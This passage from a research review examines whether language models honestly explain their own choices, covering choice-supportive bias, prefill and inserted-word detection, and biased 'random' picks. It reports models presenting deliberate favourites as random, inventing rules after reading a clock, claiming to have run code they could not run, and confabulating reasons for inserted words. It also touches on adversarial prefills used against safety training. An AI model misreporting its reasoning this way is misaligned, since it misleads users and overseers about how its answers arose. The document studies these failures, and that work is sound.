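Zhuang, Cao and colleagues describe *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* as the first thorough study of choice-supportive bias in AI agents. *Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation* (2025) is about reducing that bias. The experiments most relevant to explanations vary what a model is told about where a piece of text came from.

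In *Who Flips?* (2026), Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues had seven models write arguments for wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. Each model then answered the same question in a new conversation, and if it was right, the researchers showed it one of its own arguments for a wrong answer. Half the time, they also told the model that it had produced this reasoning in an earlier session. This was true but misleading, because they left out that they had told the model which answer to argue for.

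On average, the models abandoned a correct answer 48.7% of the time when given only an argument for another answer, and 55.7% of the time when also told that they had chosen that other answer. The rate rose in all seven models, from an increase of 0.5 percentage points in a model that nearly always gave in anyway to 18.7 in a small Qwen model. GPT-5.1 went from 23.4% to 30.4%. So the claim made an argument more persuasive even when the argument opposed the answer the model had just given. The argument itself had a much larger effect than the claim, especially on questions without a provable answer. The models gave up correct answers 74.7% of the time in professional law and 20.9% in elementary mathematics.

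It also matters to people whether they think a choice was their own, as in the experiment with blind choices of holiday. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, looked for a similar effect in GPT-4o. They had it write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, then asked it to rate him and told it to ignore the essay. In some conversations they told it which essay to write, and in others they said it could choose freely but one kind would be more useful to them.

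The ratings followed the essays in both cases. The gap between the two groups was 1.8 standard deviations when the model was ordered to write its essay and 2.3 when it was supposedly given a free choice. Lehr and colleagues accept that the essay's tone may carry over into later text without any human-like process, but argue that this would not explain the effect of choice, which they attribute to an analogue of a self. A published commentary, *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, objects that seemingly irrelevant features of a prompt can drastically change responses without any analogue of a self. In their *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr and colleagues say that they claimed only that GPT-4o mimics the human effect, and offer new data against the objection.

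The commentary's explanation seems sufficient to predict the result. Someone who willingly praises a leader usually likes that leader more than someone who does so under orders, and a model trained on human writing could continue the two conversations accordingly. In any case, most of the shift occurred even when the model wasn't offered a choice. The practical consequence for self-explanations is the same under either theory, because what a model has written changes what it later presents as its honest opinion.

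A model's stated confidence seems to be tied to its answer in a similar way. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) asked eight models to answer questions and state their confidence. The models later saw their answers again and decided whether to give them to a user or withhold them. Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right. So if a model defends B and says it is very sure, its stated confidence is better evidence that it will stand by B than that B is correct.

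### Rereading, and agreeing with the user

Wu's two experiments differ in whether the original choice was still visible. The annotators could no longer see the response they had picked, and their only record was the misleading page. The models were given a false account of their original answer, but that answer was still in the text. A closer human equivalent would be to give people their own signed notes and then misquote the notes to them. Most people would presumably object, as most of the models did.

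The false account comes from the user, and models tend to agree with users, a habit called sycophancy. Training on human ratings can encourage this because people often reward agreement. A model that accepts "you preferred Response A" may have failed to check its own answer, or it may have detected the mistake and gone along with it. Wu made agreement easy by asking what makes A stronger, which is a request to argue for A.

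Wu's control condition shows that asking again in the same friendly tone is not enough to cause a reversal, but the user's authority and the false content always appeared together, so their effects can't be separated. The pressure condition is more informative. Many models that gave in to a user's opinion almost always corrected the same user's misstatement of fact, so they do not agree with everything a user says. For the six models that accepted more of the false statements, agreement with the user remains a plausible explanation.

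A researcher could test whether the model is merely being agreeable by making the same false statement about a third party. Suppose the conversation records that another judge chose B, and the user says that this judge preferred A and asks why. A merely agreeable model should explain the judge's preference for A as readily as it explains its own. The researcher could also ask the model afterwards which response it chose in its first message. If it correctly says B after just explaining why it preferred A, it had the information and went along with the user anyway.

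Kumaran and colleagues' experiment largely avoids this problem. In the condition without advice, nobody favoured either answer, so agreement with a user cannot explain why showing the model the first answer raised its confidence.

### What happens when chance picked the first answer

Wu ran the models at temperature zero, so their first choice was always the response they scored higher, apart from rounding. Wu then falsely told them that they had chosen the other one. Most of the models rejected this statement because their own earlier words contradicted it. Sampling can also leave a model with the lower-scoring answer, but then that answer really is in the text and nothing there contradicts it. If the model relied on the text in the same way, it would be more likely to defend whichever answer had been sampled.

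Kumaran and colleagues did sample the first answers, at temperature 1, and their figures allow a rough estimate of how often chance went against the model. With the first answer hidden, Gemma changed its answer in 85.0% of trials after contrary advice and almost never after supportive advice. For the average to be 32.5%, it must have changed in about 12% of trials without advice. If q is the probability of the less likely option, two independent draws differ with probability

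2q(1 − q)

Half of this is q(1 − q), which is never more than q. So if sampling alone caused the 12%, the less likely option made up at least 6% of the first answers. The true figure could be somewhat lower, because the different wording of the second prompt may have caused some of the changes.

When Gemma could see its first answer and received no advice, it kept that answer in all 12,000 trials. Many of these were almost certainly answers to which it had assigned a lower probability before sampling. But the prompt allowed only a letter as the final answer, so Gemma never had to explain why it kept them. The models in Wu's study did give reasons, but for choices that did not involve random sampling.

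## Words forced into a model's answer

Most of the models Wu tested could reject a false account of their answer because the real answer was still in the conversation. They can't make that check if someone changes the answer itself. The only sign of the change is then that the model was unlikely to have written the new text. Random sampling can also produce text that the model was unlikely to write, because the decoder sometimes draws a token the network gave a low probability. If models can't recognise an unlikely word that someone else inserted, they are unlikely to notice one that sampling produced.

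### An odd word and a planted idea

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested how Anthropic's Claude models respond to words forced into their answers. Lindsey gave the model a short sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall", and asked what word came to mind. He then prefilled the reply with a random word, such as "bread", so that it appeared in the model's turn as if the model had written it. When he asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?", Claude Opus 4.1 usually said it had not meant to say the word.

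A model can disown "bread" without self-knowledge, because any reader can see that the word has nothing to do with a painting. Lindsey wanted to know what the model compares the word with. The model might reread the sentence and work out again what it would have said, or it might use the states it computed before the word appeared, which already contained a prediction of the reply.

To tell these possibilities apart, Lindsey changed the network's earlier states without changing the text. Lindsey first recorded the network's activations just before its reply to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for 100 other words. This gave a list of numbers representing the concept of bread, which Lindsey then added to the network's states at the positions of the sentence about the painting.

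When the concept was planted there, Opus 4.1 became more likely to say it had meant the word, and it made up a reason why the word had come to mind. In one published example, the model confidently gave a plausible reason. In the "bread" example, the reason was so strange that the model backed away from it.

Lindsey repeated the test with 50 random pairs of sentence and word, and had another Claude model judge whether each reply claimed the word as intended. Several controls narrow down the explanation:

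- Planting the concept of an unrelated word reduced the apologies less, so a general disturbance of the network can't account for the effect.
- Planting the right concept later, while the network processed the question about intent, had no similar effect. If the concept merely made the model keener to talk about bread, it should have worked there too.
- The model could still copy out the original sentence with the concept planted in it, so the planting had not simply overwritten the text.

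The timing control is the most informative because it indicates that the model's verdict depends on what the network computed before the word appeared. Those earlier states may not amount to an intention, however. Planting "bread" also changes how the network represents the sentence, so the word would fit better even if the model only checked whether it suited the sentence. Lindsey accepts that the model could be using anything between the raw text and a finished prediction.

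Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 showed the largest effect, and many other Claude models showed a smaller one. For this comparison, Lindsey used the network layer and planting strength that worked best for each model. With 50 trials per setting, a rate near one half has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the best of many settings would show some effect even if planting did nothing. The smaller effects are therefore weak evidence, but the result for Opus 4.1 is stronger because it held over a range of layers slightly past the middle of the network.

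When the model claimed the word after the concept was planted, it was partly right, because the concept may well have made "bread" a likely reply. But it invented the reason it gave, since Lindsey had supplied the word. A sampled answer is more like this case than like the plain prefill, because the network gave it a substantial probability before it appeared. If models check a word against their earlier predictions, an answer B with a probability of 0.40 should easily pass that check.

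### Nineteen models that could not write "the"

Lindsey asked models directly about a single word, while *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) examined what models write when nobody asks them about the changed word. In each trial, software replaced every "the" the model wrote with the same other word, such as "scarf", and the model continued from the altered text. Cetoli tested 19 open models on 100 factual questions with 101 replacement words, or 10,100 trials per model.

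One of the measures was surprisal, which is how unexpected a token was to the model:

s = −ln p

Here p is the token's probability, and surprisal is measured in nats. Cetoli averaged the surprisal of the eight tokens after each replacement, leaving out the inserted word because the model had not chosen it, and compared this average with that of an undisturbed answer to the same question. The models always chose the most likely token, so a rise in surprisal means that even the most likely token had become less probable.

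Surprisal rose in all 19 models, by between 0.06 and 0.54 nats. The geometric mean probability of the chosen tokens therefore fell by between 6% and 42%, since a rise of d nats multiplies it by exp(−d). Three of the 19 models also judged the replies. Fewer than 0.1% of replies mentioned that two words had been swapped, and the models whose surprisal rose most were not the ones that commented most.

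| Model | Rise in surprisal (nats) | Replies that remarked on an odd word | Replies that mentioned a substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.54 | 13% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.40 | 3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.18 | 46% | 1.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.14 | 13% | 0.1% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 0.06 | 1% | 0.0% |

Depending on the model, between 62% and 97% of replies became incoherent, repetitive or fixated on the odd word. Between 12% and 48% still gave the correct answer. When asked for the capital of Australia, Gemma 4 31B wrote "Canoeberra" and then corrected this to Canberra.

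Models that commented on the odd word usually confabulated, giving a false explanation for it. Gemma 3 27B wrote that it had been trying to be playful. Qwen2.5-14B called "doormat" a typo in the user's question, although the user had not written it. Qwen2.5-72B ended an answer about the days of the week with "Rowboat" and added, "I meant to say 'That's all!' instead of 'Rowboat.' My mistake!" There is no sign that it had meant to say "That's all!"

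Cetoli concludes that every model registers the switch internally, but almost none can describe what happened. The rise in surprisal shows that the damaged text was harder to continue, but not that the network had marked a word as inserted. Any program that predicts text should be less certain after "There are 26 letters in doormat", whoever wrote it.

The second half is true of these replies, but the test was hard. The software kept replacing words while the models commented, so Qwen2.5-32B wrote that "Lantern is replaced with lantern" and could not name the missing word. Typos are also far more common in training text than software that swaps words, so a typo is a reasonable first guess. On the other hand, the judges were sometimes generous. They counted one reply as aware of the switch because it said that "hammock" should be replaced with "Sunday", which corrects a list of days but doesn't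 describe what the software did.

One of the replacements was "Mandela effect", a popular name for a false memory that many people share. Cetoli wondered whether this hint would help models recognise the tampering. Models remarked on the phrase more often than on ordinary words (22% of replies against 16%), but their replies also became incoherent more often (89% against 78%).

### How a model reacts to its own text

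Damaged text would confuse any reader, so sensible text written by another model is a better test of self-recognition. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) had five chat models answer the same 20 questions, then ran every model over all the answers and recorded its uncertainty about each next token.

Their measure of uncertainty was entropy, the average surprisal of the possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities:

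H = −sum_i p_i ln p_i

In the legal case, where A has a probability of 0.60 and B has 0.40, the entropy is 0.6 × 0.51 + 0.4 × 0.92 = 0.67 nats. An entropy of zero would mean that the model gave one candidate for the next token a probability of 1.

All five models had lower entropy on their own answers than on any other model's. The gap was between 0.1 and 0.4 nats in models with about 70 billion parameters and close to zero in models with about 2 billion. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B, which was trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant, had no gap, so something in assistant training seems to produce it. In a family of models with public checkpoints from each stage of training, the gap first appeared when the model learned from example conversations, and only for text in the assistant's turn. Later stages extended it to text outside that turn.

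G. and Lindsey traced part of the effect to surprise. They took a fixed text, added one token from a chosen rank in the model's distribution, and measured how the entropy changed. The results roughly followed a straight line:

(H′ − H) / H ≈ a × (S − H) / H + β

S is the surprisal of the added token, H is the entropy before it and H′ is the entropy after it. a and β come from fitting the line to the data. A token that is more surprising than expected makes the model less certain about what follows, and a less surprising one makes it more certain. The slope a was similar for chat conversations and web pages, but β was strongly negative in chat conversations, so there the model became more certain even after a token exactly as surprising as expected.

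A network's own text contains few unexpected tokens, so this mechanism would tend to keep its entropy low. To test whether the network uses a measure of surprise, G. and Lindsey located activation patterns that tracked the surprisal of the latest token. Pushing the network towards the pattern for high surprisal raised its entropy, and pushing it the other way lowered it. Activation patterns that tracked entropy itself had hardly any effect. Pushing the network across their whole range, 0.93 nats, changed its entropy by only 0.04 nats in chat conversations.

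This is the most direct evidence so far that a network keeps and uses information about how unlikely its last token was. Most of it comes from one model, Llama 3.1 70B, which is much less capable than current systems.

The same model also reacted to a forced choice of topic. Given a request like "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", it tended to pick the same food in most of 50 runs, while the base model's choices varied more. G. and Lindsey then made the reply begin "Haggis is" and measured the entropy of the rest. For all eight topics they tried, the entropy was higher after an open request like this one than after a request to describe the topic itself. In the base model it was lower. Haggis is a reasonable answer to a request for an interesting food, so the chat model was probably reacting to the mismatch with what it would have said, although an open request may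 also leave more ways to continue.

Models are less good at recognising their own text when asked about it. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, found that Claude Opus 4.5 never disowned text it had written. When inserted text contradicted its usual preferences, however, it identified the text as inserted in only 9% to 35% of cases, depending on the insertion method. Averaging its success on the two kinds of text gives an accuracy of about 55% to 68%, where guessing would give 50%. Models rarely mentioned that text had been inserted unless asked.

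### A separate route for explicit reports

G. and Lindsey found that Llama did not rely on an internal measure of surprise when it reported that a reply wasn't its own, though one would expect a network with such a measure to use it. They told Llama there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the beginning of its reply. Llama had to answer the question, analyse its answer, and finish with a verdict of "prefilled" or "not prefilled".

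For five topics, the model correctly judged a short forced opening to be "prefilled", with a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. G. and Lindsey then edited the key-value cache, replacing the stored numbers for the open request ("Think of a food") with those for the specific one ("Describe haggis"). The probability of a "prefilled" verdict fell below 0.01 for four topics and to 0.16 for the fifth.

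The reverse also worked. When the model had chosen its own topic and the researchers put the numbers for a different, specific request into the cache, it wrongly reported a prefill. The edit could produce this error for all eight topics, but not at every timing.

The edit worked even when it was made after the model had finished its answer, just before the model began to analyse it. This suggests that the model compares the answer with the cached request only when it has to give a verdict. G. and Lindsey split the effect of the edit into the part that lay along the surprise and entropy patterns and the rest. The part along those patterns left the verdict unchanged on its own, while the rest reproduced the whole effect.

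G. and Lindsey describe the numbers cached for the user's request as a store of the model's intention, but those numbers also contain the request itself. After the edit, the model is in effect judging whether "Haggis is" is a natural start to a description of haggis, which it is. If the model has written about pizza and the cache now holds a request for haggis, any reader would suspect that something was wrong. So the experiment shows where the model gets the information for its verdict, but not that it had chosen a topic and remembered the choice.

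The separation between the two routes matters more for self-explanations. A surprising token can make a network less certain, but the model can still write about that token without using this information. This would fit Cetoli's finding that models with a large rise in surprisal often produced no comment.

The model's stated reasons for its verdict are also doubtful. In one transcript, it said the first sentence of its reply was "a bit more poetic than my usual tone" and concluded that someone had prefilled it. The instructions had suggested looking for differences in style. But editing the cached request changed verdicts even though the answer stayed the same, so style was at most part of the cause.

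### Why the results differ

Claude Opus 4.1 usually disowned a forced word, while Cetoli's models almost never said that anyone had switched one. Part of the gap comes from the scoring. Lindsey counted a reply as a success if the model apologized or called the word an accident, so the apology for "Rowboat" would have counted too. Cetoli required the model to say that one word had replaced another. A model that calls "bread" an accident is right that it did not intend the word, but may be wrong about the cause, because Lindsey put it there.

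Lindsey also asked the model a question that offered "an accident" as one of two answers, and let it reply in an undisturbed turn. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) put the same question to ten open models. The answers varied between model families and changed when the question was about tampering instead, including when the inserted text was harmless.

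The wording of the question can matter even when the inserted word is obviously odd. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) told two large open models that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into their networks. The model's reply in the conversation was normally "Ok.", but in one version they replaced it with an unrelated word, such as "Bread." They then asked whether the model detected an injected thought. Neither model ever said yes unless they had also planted a concept in its network. This was correct, because a word in the text is not a planted concept. But someone who took it as a test of whether models notice odd words would have concluded that they never do.

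When Lederman and Mahowald planted a concept, the models often reported that something was there but named the wrong thing. Qwen gave 4,733 wrong answers that named a specific concept, and about three quarters of them were "apple". At many settings the models were just as likely to say that another model had received an injected thought, so some of these reports reflect a general tendency to say yes. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that, at the settings where the models did distinguish their own case from the other model's, they can detect that something is unusual without identifying it. The concept they name is then a guess that doesn't come from introspection, much as Nisbett and Wilson thought people's explanations don't. A model could similarly detect that its answer was unlikely and then invent a reason for it.

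The models were also very different. Cetoli used only models small enough to run on a single graphics card, some of them compressed, while Lindsey tested Opus 4.1, then Anthropic's most capable public model. Anthropic also trains its models to resist prefills, which people use to get around safety training. Size alone probably doesn't explain the different results, because Cetoli found no clear relation between a model's size and how often it noticed the switch.

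In both experiments, the decoder was extremely unlikely to sample the inserted words, such as "bread" in response to a crooked painting or "scarf" in place of "the". The forced opening about haggis was more like an ordinary sampled answer, and the model detected it only after being warned that half of all replies contained a prefill.

### What an ordinary draw leaves behind

A token with a probability of 0.3 has a surprisal of 1.2 nats, and one with a probability of 0.001 has 6.9. G. and Lindsey subtract the entropy, which is the expected surprisal of a token drawn at temperature 1, from the token's surprisal. This measures oddness better than surprisal alone. For example, if a model picks a number from 1 to 1,000 with equal probabilities, every answer has a surprisal of 6.9 nats, but none is strange.

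| Sampled answer | Probability | Surprisal | Entropy before the draw | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, at odds of 60/40 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.67 | −0.16 |
| B, at odds of 60/40 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| B, at odds of 95/5 | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.20 | 2.80 |
| B, at odds of 99.9/0.1 | 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.01 | 6.90 |
| One of 1,000 equally likely numbers | 0.001 | 6.91 | 6.91 | 0 |

In the legal case, the less likely answer is only 0.24 nats more surprising than expected, a faint sign that the draw went against the model. At odds of 95/5 the sign is much clearer, but the decoder draws B in only one run in twenty. The sign therefore gets clearer as such draws become rarer. With top-p set to 0.99, the decoder could not draw the answer with a probability of 0.001 at all.

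Suppose that in half of all runs the decoder samples the answer to the legal question, and in the other half a researcher tosses a coin and types A or B. A judge who knows the model's exact probabilities sees that the answer is B. The probability that the researcher typed it is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.4) = 0.56

If the answer is A, the probability that the researcher chose it is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.6), or 45%. The judge does best by attributing every B to the researcher and every A to the decoder, which is right 55% of the time. No model could do better from the answer alone, however good its access to its own states. If the researcher instead picks one of 50 random words, and the model would have written that word with a probability of 0.001, the probability that the researcher chose it is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.001), or 95%.

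So a model's success with "bread" is weak evidence of whether it would notice an unlucky draw in a close case. A sampled B also has nothing foreign in it to detect. The model would be right to accept B as its own answer, and wrong only if it added that B had been its clear preference. To avoid this mistake, it would need to report the odds, which is a different ability from detecting an inserted word.

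The text a model has written can contain evidence of the temperature at which it was sampled. In the legal case, the expected surprisal, measured with the network's own probabilities, is 0.64 nats if the decoder samples at a temperature of 0.5, 0.67 at 1 and 0.69 at 2. These differences are tiny for one token but could add up to a noticeable amount over hundreds. G. and Lindsey found a related effect in the Llama base model, whose entropy fell as it wrote at low temperatures and rose at a high one.

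Such a trace concerns the text as a whole and doesn't identify which sampled word decided the answer. If the model reasons before it answers, that word may be the one that turned the argument towards the statute's purpose. At a probability of 0.40, it would have a surprisal of 0.92 nats, but so would many words that didn't affect the verdict.

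## Models asked to choose at random

A model that invents reasons for a chance outcome makes its answer look more reasoned than it was. A model can also make the opposite mistake and attribute to chance a choice that a preference shaped. Researchers can study this second mistake by asking a model to choose at random. Any steady preference is then an error, and a model that says "I picked at random" is making a claim about how it reached its answer.

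### A tie-breaker with favourites

*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which models settled ties for a group of friends planning a weekend in Los Angeles. The options came from a list of 100 legal activities, including a hike in a state park, bear hunting, a strip-club crawl and a Scientology orientation. Each model first scored every activity 20 times, from 0 (strongly dislike) to 100 (strongly prefer). Then, in new conversations, the user gave the model two activities from the list and asked it to "pick one completely at random" without factoring in any preferences. There were 10,000 pairings, so each activity came up about 200 times.

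A fair model would choose each activity in about half of its pairings, regardless of the score it had given that activity. Betley and colleagues therefore measured bias as the correlation, across the 100 activities, between a model's average score for an activity and how often the model chose it. They tested each model without tools, with a clock that returned the time in seconds to six decimal places, and with a tool that flipped a fair coin.

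| Model (reasoning setting) | No tools | Clock | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (extra high) | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (extra high) | 0.68 | 0.58 | −0.04 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (high) | 0.61 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (extra high) | 0.46 | −0.24 | −0.10 |

None of the correlations for the coin was clearly different from zero. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no bias at their maximum reasoning setting, and the bias shrank in both Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as reasoning effort rose. For the clock, Opus 4.8 was slightly biased against its favourites at the setting in the table, so its choices there weren't random either.

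The correlation of 0.82 means that GPT-5.5's choices followed its scores closely, but it doesn't measure how far those choices were from an even split. If a model chose its least favourite activity in 40% of pairings and its favourite in 60%, with the other activities' rates spread evenly in between, its correlation would be about 0.85 with 200 pairings per activity.

### Rules made after the reading

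The last digit of the clock reading works as well as a coin flip if the model sets a rule before checking the time, such as an even digit meaning the first option. GPT-5.5 checked the clock in every run, but often made up the rule only after seeing the time.

Betley and colleagues show how this works in two runs of Claude Opus 4.7. The model was choosing between climbing Mount Baldy, which it had scored at 73, and bottle service at a nightclub, which it had scored at 20.5. In one run, it got its reading and then decided that an even number meant the first option, the mountain. In the other run, the same rule would have selected the nightclub, but the model used a different rule that selected the mountain.

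Neither run needs a false statement about the clock. The reading was real and the model applied its rule correctly, but the reading no longer decided the result. Suppose a model looks at the time and then considers two rules, one based on whether the last digit is even and one based on the digit before it. Each rule picks the nightclub half the time, but both do so only a quarter of the time. If the model uses whichever rule suits it, the mountain wins 75% of the time. With k independent rules to choose from, the favourite wins with probability

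1 − 0.5^k

so three rules give 87.5%. A model that is willing to reverse a rule can get its favourite every time.

Betley and colleagues suggest that the coin gave less opportunity for this because coin flips have a customary rule, in which heads means the first option and tails the second. The reason in "The number was even, so I picked the hike" is then selected rather than invented, since the number really was even.

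Someone who can see the whole run can check whether the model stated its rule before the reading, which is useful but not conclusive. A model that stated its rule after the reading might have used the same rule for any reading, and models occasionally stated a rule first and then subtly changed it when the result wasn't the option they favoured.

### How many runs were biased

Suppose that a share b of runs deliberately pick the favoured activity and the rest choose fairly. The favourite then wins in all of the first group and half of the second. If p is the overall share of runs in which it wins,

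p = b + (1 − b)/2, so b = 2(p − 0.5)

If a model picks the favourite 80% of the time, b is 2 × (0.8 − 0.5), or 60%. Out of 100 runs, 60 are biased and pick the favourite. The other 40 are fair, and 20 of those also pick it by chance.

Nobody can tell from the pick alone which of the 80 runs that picked the favourite were biased. A fair coin would also have picked the favourite in about half of the 60 biased runs, so the bias may have changed the result in only about 30. A user who gets "Mount Baldy" may therefore have got the same answer a fair coin would have given.

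The division into biased and fair runs is also only a way of counting. Every run may have given the favourite a probability of 0.80, with the decoder drawing from that. In that case all the runs were equally biased, and those that chose the nightclub had the same preference behind them as those that chose the hike. "I picked at random" would then be true in the sense that there was a random draw. But the friends asked for even odds and got 80/20, so an honest answer would have mentioned that the odds favoured the hike.

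Betley and colleagues point out that this makes the bias hard to train away. Reinforcement learning rewards or penalizes individual answers, and neither "Mount Baldy" nor "the nightclub" is wrong. The bias appears only when someone compares many runs.

### What the models said about their picks

Another Claude model read the reasoning, or a summary of it where the company hides the original, and judged how each model had presented its choice. Models rarely admitted to picking a favourite. They usually described the choice as random, or said that a language model can't be perfectly random but that they would try. The replies that users saw were even less candid. Betley and colleagues found many cases in which a model deliberately chose one option in its reasoning, then suggested in its reply that the choice was random.

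Those cases are worse than confabulation, because the model had already written out the real basis for its choice when it wrote the reply. Cases without written reasoning are less clear. Without tools, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote out reasoning in only 1.7% of runs at the setting in the table. In the rest, its preference presumably acted through the probabilities of the two options, and the model may have had no usable information about that when it called the choice random. The scoring also counted replies that didn't mention the method as denying bias, which seems reasonable here because a user who asked for a random pick will assume that a bare answer was chosen at random.

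The models may also have given activities such as bear hunting and strip clubs low scores because they could harm the user's health or reputation, rather than because of the models' own preferences. To test this, Betley and colleagues asked the models how good each activity would be for the user's welfare and reputation. These ratings predicted GPT-5.5's choices almost as well as its preference scores did, with correlations of 0.80 and 0.82.

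They then calculated how well each score predicted the choices after removing what the other score could explain. Without tools, the preference score predicted choices better than the welfare score for Claude Opus 4.7 (0.44 against 0.08) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.39 against 0.03). For GPT-5.5, both scores predicted the choices (0.49 and 0.40). For Claude Opus 4.8, the welfare score was the better predictor (0.35 against 0.14). Models rated a tour of a slaughterhouse, for example, about average for the user's welfare, but they gave it a low preference score and seldom picked it.

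Betley and colleagues conclude that preferences usually fit better, but they can't rule out the welfare explanation. Neither score excludes a third explanation, that a hike may simply be a more typical thing for an assistant to recommend. Which explanation is right matters to anyone who wants to know what the models value, but much less to the friends, who asked for a random choice and didn't get one under any of the three.

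### Favourite random numbers

When asked for a random number, language models choose some numbers more often than others, even though no number is a better answer than another. Coronado-Blázquez (2025), in *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, asked six models for random numbers 75,600 times, in seven languages and at six temperatures. The most common answers were 3 and 4 for the range 1 to 5, 5 and 7 for 1 to 10, and 37, 47 and 73 for 1 to 100.

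One of the models, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, wrote out its reasoning. It usually tried several methods in a single run.

| Method in the reasoning | Approximate share of runs | What the model wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Computer code | Over 60% | Often claimed to have run a Python function, though it had no means of running code |
| Dice, coins or spinners | 60% | Listed the results of seven coin flips and converted them to 74 |
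| Instinct | 60% | Chose a number outright, often a famous one such as 42 or 73 |
| A random word | 50% | Counted the letters or added up their places in the alphabet |
| The date or time | 30% | Took the time to be 3:14:23 PM and turned the 23 seconds into a 3 |
| Personal details | 30% | Gave its birthday as the 15th of the month |

The model ran on a local computer without internet access, and it had no clock to consult and no birthday. When it claimed to have run code, it was plainly confabulating. Proposing to imagine a die is less misleading, but an imagined die lands on whatever number the model is likely to produce, and the result was about as predictable as the other models' answers. In the clock example, the arithmetic led to 3, the most common answer for that range. The final answer often differed from the number the reasoning had reached.

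Microsoft's Phi-4 sometimes added a note about its answer, although the prompt had asked for only the number. In some notes it wrote that it couldn't generate random numbers and that the number it gave was a placeholder. In others it wrote that every request would produce a different number. This was far from true, since Phi-4 was one of three models that answered 7 in about 80% of all requests for a number from 1 to 10.

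Repeated sampling gives only an estimate of a model's odds. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, calculated them directly for 18 families of open models. The calculation has to include the probability that the model stops after the number, because a model that has written "1" may be on its way to "17". Ansari then measured how far the probabilities were from even:

D = ½ × sum_n |P(n) − 1/N|

P(n) is the probability that the model names n, given that it names a number in the range, and N is the size of the range. D is zero if all numbers are equally likely. For a choice from 1 to 30, the maximum of D is 0.967, which occurs when one number has all the probability.

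Ansari compared 15 models before and after companies trained them to follow instructions, and all 15 chose less evenly afterwards. When Ansari began the reply with "Answer:", D, a measure of unevenness, rose from 0.135 to 0.966 for Google's Gemma 3 4B, almost the maximum. The trained model gave 17 a probability of 0.9996, so it would name another number about once in 2,500 requests. A top-p of 0.95 typically raised D by only 0.035, so the decoder's settings had little to do with the unevenness.

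If Gemma's output states that it chose 17 at random, that is wrong for practical purposes, because 17 had nearly all the probability before sampling. The same statement would be nearly true for the untrained version of OLMo 2 7B, whose most likely number had a probability of only 0.045, compared with 0.033 if all the numbers were equally likely. A user can't tell from the statement alone which case applies.

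The favourites also differ between models, and a model's favourite before training doesn't predict its favourite afterwards. But the trained models share two habits, avoiding multiples of ten and almost never choosing the first or last number in the range. Ansari compares this with an older psychological study by Kubovy and Psotka. Across that study and three earlier ones, 28.4% of 1,770 people named 7 when asked for a digit. Kubovy and Psotka thought people were trying to give an answer that looked spontaneous, and 0 and 1 seemed too obvious. Trained models may similarly be trying to give an answer that looks random, although Kubovy and Psotka's theory didn't include avoiding multiples of ten.

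Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, found part of the mechanism behind such a preference. They asked a small Qwen model for a number from 1 to 40 in various new wordings, and it answered 17 in 2% of sampled replies. When they set a single unit's activity to zero, the figure rose to 77%. Switching off any of 100 other units had almost no effect on the probability of 17. Huang and Liu thus changed the preference without changing the decoder's random numbers, though they don't claim to have explained where it comes from.

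### Knowing the odds without drawing at them

These failures are odd because the decoder is a good source of randomness. To flip a fair coin, a model only has to give "heads" and "tails" equal probabilities and let the decoder draw one. But a model that can correctly state that a coin is fair may still give the two tokens unequal probabilities. If the model reasons before answering, the tokens sampled during its reasoning may already have determined the answer.

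Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping Against All Odds*, found that Llama 3.1 70B was good at judging whether 100 computer-generated coin flips fitted a stated probability, but much worse at producing flips that fitted. When the prompt stated only the probability of a one, the frequency of ones in the model's flips was off by an average of 25 percentage points across 101 probabilities. Stating the probabilities of both outcomes halved the error. Longer written reasoning did not reliably help the models they tested.

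The error fell to about 6 points when software supplied a flip and the model only had to accept or reject it. Suppose the target is 80% ones and the software flips a fair coin. The model should accept all of the ones and a quarter of the zeros, which leaves ones and zeros in a ratio of 4 to 1. It still has to choose at random which zeros to accept, but this was evidently easier than producing the flip itself.

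More capable models have the same trouble. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) found that Gemini and Qwen models described a distribution correctly in their reasoning but then failed to sample from it. A model asked to choose evenly among "left", "right", "up", "down" and "fire" favoured "up". When the researchers moved "up" and "down" to the front of the list, it favoured "left" and "right", so it was probably responding to position rather than the words. Changing the temperature did not solve the problem.

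The models did well once the prompt included a random number. Given 0.639 and a list of seven colours, a Qwen model multiplied the number by seven to get 4.48, rounded down to 4 and, counting from zero, correctly took the fifth colour, purple. So the models can use a random number to make a choice, but they are bad at producing the randomness themselves. Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026) drew 100 answers from every model to each of the 448 sampling problems in their test, *UnpredictaBench*. No model produced a plausible set of answers on more than 40% of the problems. GPT-5.4 did so on 15% with its reasoning switched off, slightly less than a Qwen model with 2 billion parameters.

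### Checking a claim of randomness

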